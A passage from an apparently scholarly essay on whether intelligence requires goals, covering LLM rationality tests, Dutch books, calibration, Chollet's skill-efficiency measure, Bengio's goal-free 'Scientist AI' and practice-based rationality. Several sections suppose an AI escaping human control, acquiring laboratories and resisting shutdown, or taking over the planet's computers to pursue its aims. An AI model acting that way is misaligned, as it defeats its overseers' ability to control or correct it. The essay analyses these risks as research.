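Economists test rationality by checking whether an agent's choices fit any sensible set of preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks, answering with a single letter and without reasoning first. The models never preferred a portfolio that was worse in both respects, and their preferences were rarely circular. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.

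They did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If you are choosing between two portfolios, adding a third that is clearly inferior shouldn't affect how strongly you prefer one of the original two. It did affect every model to some extent. A score of 1 would mean that the extra option made no difference:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.644 | 0.322 |
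| Llama 3.1 | 0.920 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o | 0.586 | 0.301 |

In all three families, the larger model was less rational by this measure. This is a minor counterexample to the idea that every kind of rationality improves with size. The extra option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred a portfolio, which affects its choice only when the two portfolios are nearly equal. The larger Qwen and Llama models also reacted more strongly to differences between portfolios in general, so their preferences may have had more room to shift.

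The results might have been different if the models had been able to reason before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), the tests found widespread violations, but models that reasoned more before answering satisfied the conditions much better. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' result, since some reasoning can help even if unusually long reasoning is a sign of trouble. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model version and what the choice is about, so no single score is likely to settle how rational a model is.

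Developers can also improve these scores directly. Andrews proposes penalising models during training whenever their choices violate the conditions. If developers did this, more capable models might become more coherent because developers had chosen to make them so, which is what Krueger meant by a design choice. But Andrews also mentions a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which consistency improved without being the target. They trained a model to predict events, rewarding it for getting the outcomes right, and its forecasts contradicted one another less. This is close to what the convergent rationality thesis predicts, at least for beliefs. It makes sense because contradictory forecasts can't all be accurate. A model can, however, have contradictory preferences without doing worse at the tasks it trains on.

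### Beliefs, bets and guesses

A set of forecasts can be exploited in the same way as a set of preferences. Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to a share price rising and a 70% chance to it not rising. It should then be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the price rises, and 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Somebody who sells it both tickets receives $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, so they make 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one can be made against a set of probabilities if and only if the probabilities are inconsistent.

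Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this to measure consistency. They asked models for forecasts about events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. The forecasts were substantially inconsistent, and more so when the events had more complicated logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

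A Dutch book can also exploit the way forecasts change. Suppose a model now puts the chance of rain at 50%, but the forecasts it will give after reading a weather report average 75%. *D* is the difference between the two distributions, here 0.25. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that a bettor can guarantee to take this fraction of the model's money:

$$\frac{D}{1+D}=\frac{0.25}{1.25}=20\%$$

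We can't tell from the calculation whether 50% or 75% is the better forecast. Consistent forecasts can also be very inaccurate, since a model that always forecast a 100% chance of rain in a desert would be immune to Dutch books. Epistemic rationality therefore also requires calibration, which means that 70% of the claims to which a model assigns a 70% probability should turn out to be true.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In October and November 2026, the firm found that leading models guessed on between 4% and 59% of these questions, so great ability evidently doesn't ensure that a model will hold back when it doesn't know.

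A model with a high rate of guessing can still be well calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to its answer on each of 100 questions, answers all of them and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its guessing rate is 100% because it guessed on all 30 questions it got wrong. A model that didn't answer any questions would have a rate of 0%, and we would learn nothing about its beliefs.

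The rate also doesn't measure how many false statements a model makes. A model that knows 90 of 100 answers and guesses on 60% of the rest gives six wrong answers, while one that knows only 40 and guesses on 20% of the rest gives twelve.

Guessing can even be instrumentally rational. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering whenever

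$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and not answering scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, but it should always guess if there is no penalty for wrong answers. A model whose training rewarded right answers and didn't penalise wrong ones might therefore guess constantly while representing its own uncertainty accurately. To test whether its uncertainty is accurate, we would have to ask how confident it was in each answer and compare that with how often it was right.

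## Can a system be intelligent without pursuing goals?

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated about rain without caring whether it rains. If it could also learn quickly and forecast almost anything, many people would call it intelligent, though it wouldn't be pursuing a goal in any obvious sense. This challenges Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. It is also relevant to Wei Dai's question, because instrumental rationality means serving one's goals, so the concept doesn't apply to a system without any.

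### Learning new skills

François Chollet's definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) doesn't mention goals. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and treats the skills themselves as only the result. A chess program may play superbly because its programmers built the skill in, or because it has practised on millions of games, and still fail at any new task.

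Much simplified, the idea behind Chollet's formula for a single skill is:

$$\text{efficiency}\approx\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system already knew about the task, and experience is the information it took in while learning. The difficulty of generalising depends on how far the test differs from what the system practised. Suppose two systems start with 40 bits of relevant knowledge and become equally good at a new game, but one needs 60 bits of experience and the other needs 360. The totals are 100 and 400, so the first is four times as efficient. A third system that started with a complete 5,000-bit solution would play just as well without practice but be at most a fiftieth as efficient as the first. The full measure averages over many tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives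 a simpler version, which divides the speed of learning by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it requires.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. One speaker accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. His doubt seems reasonable, since an old judge who no longer learns much may still reason brilliantly about hard cases.

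Chollet's definition also doesn't remove goals entirely. To say that a system has learned chess, we need to know that checkmate counts as success. But the tester can supply this standard, and the system needn't want to meet it.

Chollet's tests have since given goals a larger role. In the first, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation Chollet co-founded, introduces small, unfamiliar games in which nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. It still defines intelligence as efficiency, but makes goal-setting one of the four components of "agentic intelligence", alongside exploration, modelling and planning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier report, had already listed "goal acquisition" among the abilities the games would require.

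In practice, setting a goal in these games means guessing the designers' goal. A player who instead chose to arrange the coloured squares in a beautiful pattern would score nothing, however well they did it. The score also counts only moves in the game, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves without appearing less efficient.

The foundation has good reason to make the games unfamiliar. When it tested Gemini 3 on an older puzzle, the model matched numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't given the colours or named the test. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen many similar puzzles in training. By Chollet's formula, that extra experience makes a high score weaker evidence of intelligence.

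### Where do goals come from?

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence starts too late. Giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem, and they think general intelligence begins earlier, with forming or identifying the problem. An agent that can only pursue goals it already has is therefore not fully general.

Giving the agent a "universal goal" that includes every other goal wouldn't fix this either. Whatever the agent did for one part of the goal would harm another part, as when it has to make the same room both warm and cold. Legg and Hutter can answer that they never combine goals in this way, since one environment might reward warmth and another cold. But in each environment, something other than the agent has already decided what earns a reward, so Weinbaum and Veitas's main complaint still applies.

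They propose to treat intelligence as the process through which agents and their goals take shape, which they call individuation, following the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. One of their examples is a market where buyers and sellers start with very different prices for the same thing. As information spreads, the prices converge on a value nobody chose in advance. Another example is evolution. A woodpecker's beak solves the problem of getting insects out of bark very well, but nothing had that problem until there were animals that lived on such insects.

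Weinbaum and Veitas suggest measuring this kind of intelligence by combining how strongly the parts of a system affect one another with how many different things the system can do. An intelligent system needs a balance of the two. A crowd of strangers who ignore each other can do many things but has no coordination, while a marching column is well coordinated but does only one thing. They don't specify how to combine the two quantities, so we can't use the measure to rank systems. They also attribute a limited intelligence to rivers and stars, which makes their concept even broader than Flint's definition of optimisation.

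Weinbaum and Veitas are right that goals have to come from somewhere, and a baby presumably doesn't start with clear ones. But it doesn't follow that forming goals is always intelligent. Somebody might open a dictionary at random and devote her life to the first noun she saw. To explain why this is a stupid way to acquire a goal, we need a standard for judging how goals form. Their standard seems to be coordination, but then a process is intelligent because it is good at producing coordination, which is close to saying that it is good at achieving something. Their account is probably at most a complement to the usual definition, which is how they describe it.

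### A scientist that wants nothing

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a system that understands the world but has no goals. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", which are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Bengio and colleagues think that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so taking away its goals should remove most of the danger.

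Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. Suppose a program estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat, and training rewards it for the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. It scores best by reporting the probability the evidence supports. If training counted photographs of cats twice as much, the program would score best by reporting 67% when the evidence supported 50%. They regard only the program trained with this extra weight as having a preference.

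Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model, which produces theories about what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. It would weight each theory by its fit with the data and, as Legg and Hutter do with environments, by its simplicity. If two theories have equal weight, and a drug's chance of causing harm is 90% under one and 10% under the other, the answer would be 50%.

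The system would keep no memory from one question to the next. Each question would have a single correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. In 2025 the system was a research plan, and researchers had tried the methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

If it worked, the Scientist AI would be a counterexample to the view that intelligence and instrumental rationality are the same. It could be very good at learning and reasoning, and as epistemically rational as its computing power allowed, without trying to get anything. It could still earn a score under Legg and Hutter's equation in environments that reward correct answers, because the equation doesn't require an agent to want the reward.

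### Choosing what to find out

Learning about the world seems to require choosing what to look at. A chemist with a thousand untested compounds has to decide which to test first, and she needs some idea of what is worth knowing to choose sensibly. Similarly, a reasoner with limited time has to decide what to compute. A critic could conclude that an intelligent inquirer must have values, and that the Scientist AI either has hidden goals or would be a poor scientist.

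Bengio and colleagues' own account of training supports the first half of this argument. They compare the search for theories to exploring mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, where height represents a theory's probability. The explorer may miss the highest peak unless she visits every point. The system can't do that, so something has to determine where it looks next.

For experiments, they propose using information gain, which is how much an experiment can be expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. Suppose two theories are equally probable. An experiment that is certain to show which is right gains 1 bit. If a red result has an 80% chance under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, the expected gain is about 0.28 bits. If both theories predict the same result, the gain is zero. The system would propose experiments at random, with more informative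 ones more likely to be proposed, and people would carry them out. Another copy of the system would screen out dangerous proposals.

The critic is right that inquiry needs a standard of value, since information gain is one. But it is unusually harmless, because it doesn't favour either theory. A drug company that wants its drug to work has a reason to bias the trial, while someone who only wants to reduce uncertainty has a reason to keep it fair.

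However, information gain doesn't determine which questions matter. We could gain many bits by counting the grains of sand on a beach. Somebody has to decide that the theories should be about cancer rather than sand, and in Bengio and colleagues' plan, people do. People would also decide which subjects to concentrate on in training, which affects where the system's approximations are good. Their role is much like that of Russell and Subramanian's designer, who supplies a utility function that the agent needn't contain.

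The arrangement works only if the system's choices stay limited in scope. If it planned a long series of experiments to gain as much information as possible, it would have reasons to acquire laboratories and to prevent people from switching it off. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by training the system on fixed data and leaving the experiments to people. They admit that somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results.

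Another difficulty is that a forecast can affect what it describes. Customers who believe a forecast that their bank is about to fail may withdraw their money and make it fail. If they would equally believe a forecast that the bank is safe, either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone can't settle which one to give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This question has a definite answer, but it may be the wrong question when customers are about to read that answer.

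I think the reply succeeds on the main point. Inquiry needs a standard of value, but that standard can come from the people who use the system. The system can be very intelligent without goals of its own. The people and the system together are still pursuing a goal, since somebody wants the cure for cancer. The reply would fail for a machine that had to run a whole research programme by itself.

### What a goal-achiever has to know

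The Scientist AI would have a model of the world but no goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can't achieve a wide enough range of goals without a model of the world.

The theorem is about an agent that receives a goal and acts on it. A goal may have several stages, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or offer a choice between two such sequences. The number of stages is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ = 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 50% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

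The proof makes some strong assumptions about the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent must have at least two actions available, and it must always act the same way given the same history and goal.

A world model here means an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another state. We can recover it from the agent's choices alone, without observing its environment. The mouse on the icy floor ends up on the right 75% of the time when it chooses right. We offer it a choice of two goals for its next 100 attempts: to end up on the right at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. If the mouse always chooses the more achievable goal, it will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 74 and "at most *r*"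 when *r* is 75. By finding where it switches, we learn that its chance of success is about 75%.

For agents that sometimes choose badly, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With *P* = 0.75, δ = 0.2 and *n* = 201, this is about 0.05. With *n* = 2 it is 0.68, which is almost uninformative. So an agent that can handle long sequences must have an accurate model, even if the agent fails fairly often, but one that cares only about the next step needn't. To move right, the mouse only has to know that choosing right works better than choosing left, not whether it works 51% or 99% of the time.

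Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

In their theorem, Richens and colleagues assume only that an agent succeeds often enough, not that its preferences are coherent, and they recover the actual probabilities in its environment. Earlier results, such as one by the statistician Leonard Savage, assume that an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality and show that it behaves *as if* it had beliefs and a utility function, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real world.

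The theorem doesn't show the converse, that a system with an accurate model can achieve a wide range of goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have a good model and still plan badly. The rules of Go are a perfect model of the game, but no computer can work out perfect play from them. A system might also have no way to act on its predictions, like the Scientist AI, or ignore what it works out, like the altered chess program. With unlimited computing power, one could use an accurate model to find a good policy for any well-defined goal, but someone would still have to supply the goal and carry out the policy.

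"Contain" also has a fairly weak meaning here. The theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes the probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to plan. An enormous table listing a good action for every history and goal would contain a world model in this sense too.

### Following a practice

If intelligence doesn't require goals, perhaps rationality doesn't either. In *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, the writer Peli Grietzer argues that rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, rather than directing their actions at final goals. He holds that these practices have their own standards for what counts as doing them well.

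Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. A mathematician wants the subject to flourish and tries to achieve this by doing excellent mathematics, which may change what other mathematicians regard as excellent. If she only wanted as much good mathematics as possible, she might bribe journal editors or spread lies about people whose work she thought was misguided. Grietzer describes the first approach as "promote x x-ingly".

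He also gives a decision rule. The agent adds a score for how well the action itself fits the practice to a score for how much it would promote the practice later, and the second score has a lower maximum. Suppose the practice is kindness and the maximums are 10 and 3:

| Action | Kindness now | Future kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a neighbour | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Teach a class to help their neighbours | 8 | 3 | 11 |
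| Terrorise a city into being kind for ever | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent gives up a little kindness now to promote more of it later, but it will never terrorise the city, however much kindness would result.

The rule is sensible only if acting well usually promotes the practice about as effectively as anything else would. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition and accepts that there are exceptions. If a billionaire offered mathematics $100 billion on condition that a great mathematician did some long division by hand, she would do more for mathematics by doing the long division than by doing excellent mathematics. It is also unclear which actions belong to a practice. A mathematician has to take the bus to work, and an AI mathematician might decide that it had to take over the planet's computers. Grietzer thinks practices have natural boundaries that would rule out such a takeover,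 but he doesn't claim the question is easy. A reader commenting on *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, The Gradient's version of the essay, praises the formula but doubts that this kind of rationality would come naturally to AIs.

The condition doesn't obviously guarantee worthwhile practices either. Counting sand carefully might inspire more careful counting, so something like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could be true of practices as well as goals.

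Grietzer concedes in his notes that we can still describe his agents as maximising expected utility, though the utility function would look unnatural. Every behaviour maximises some utility function, and his decision rule is itself a sum of two utilities. Shah's chess player, who wants to win without cheating, has a goal that includes how she wins. If goals can include the manner of acting, Grietzer's kind agent is instrumentally rational in the ordinary sense. Grietzer has described agents whose goals we can't state as outcomes alone, but he hasn't shown that rationality needs no goals. MEG doesn't let utility depend on actions, so it could underestimate how goal-directed such an agent is by treating each refusal of a cruel shortcut as a failure to pursue kindness.
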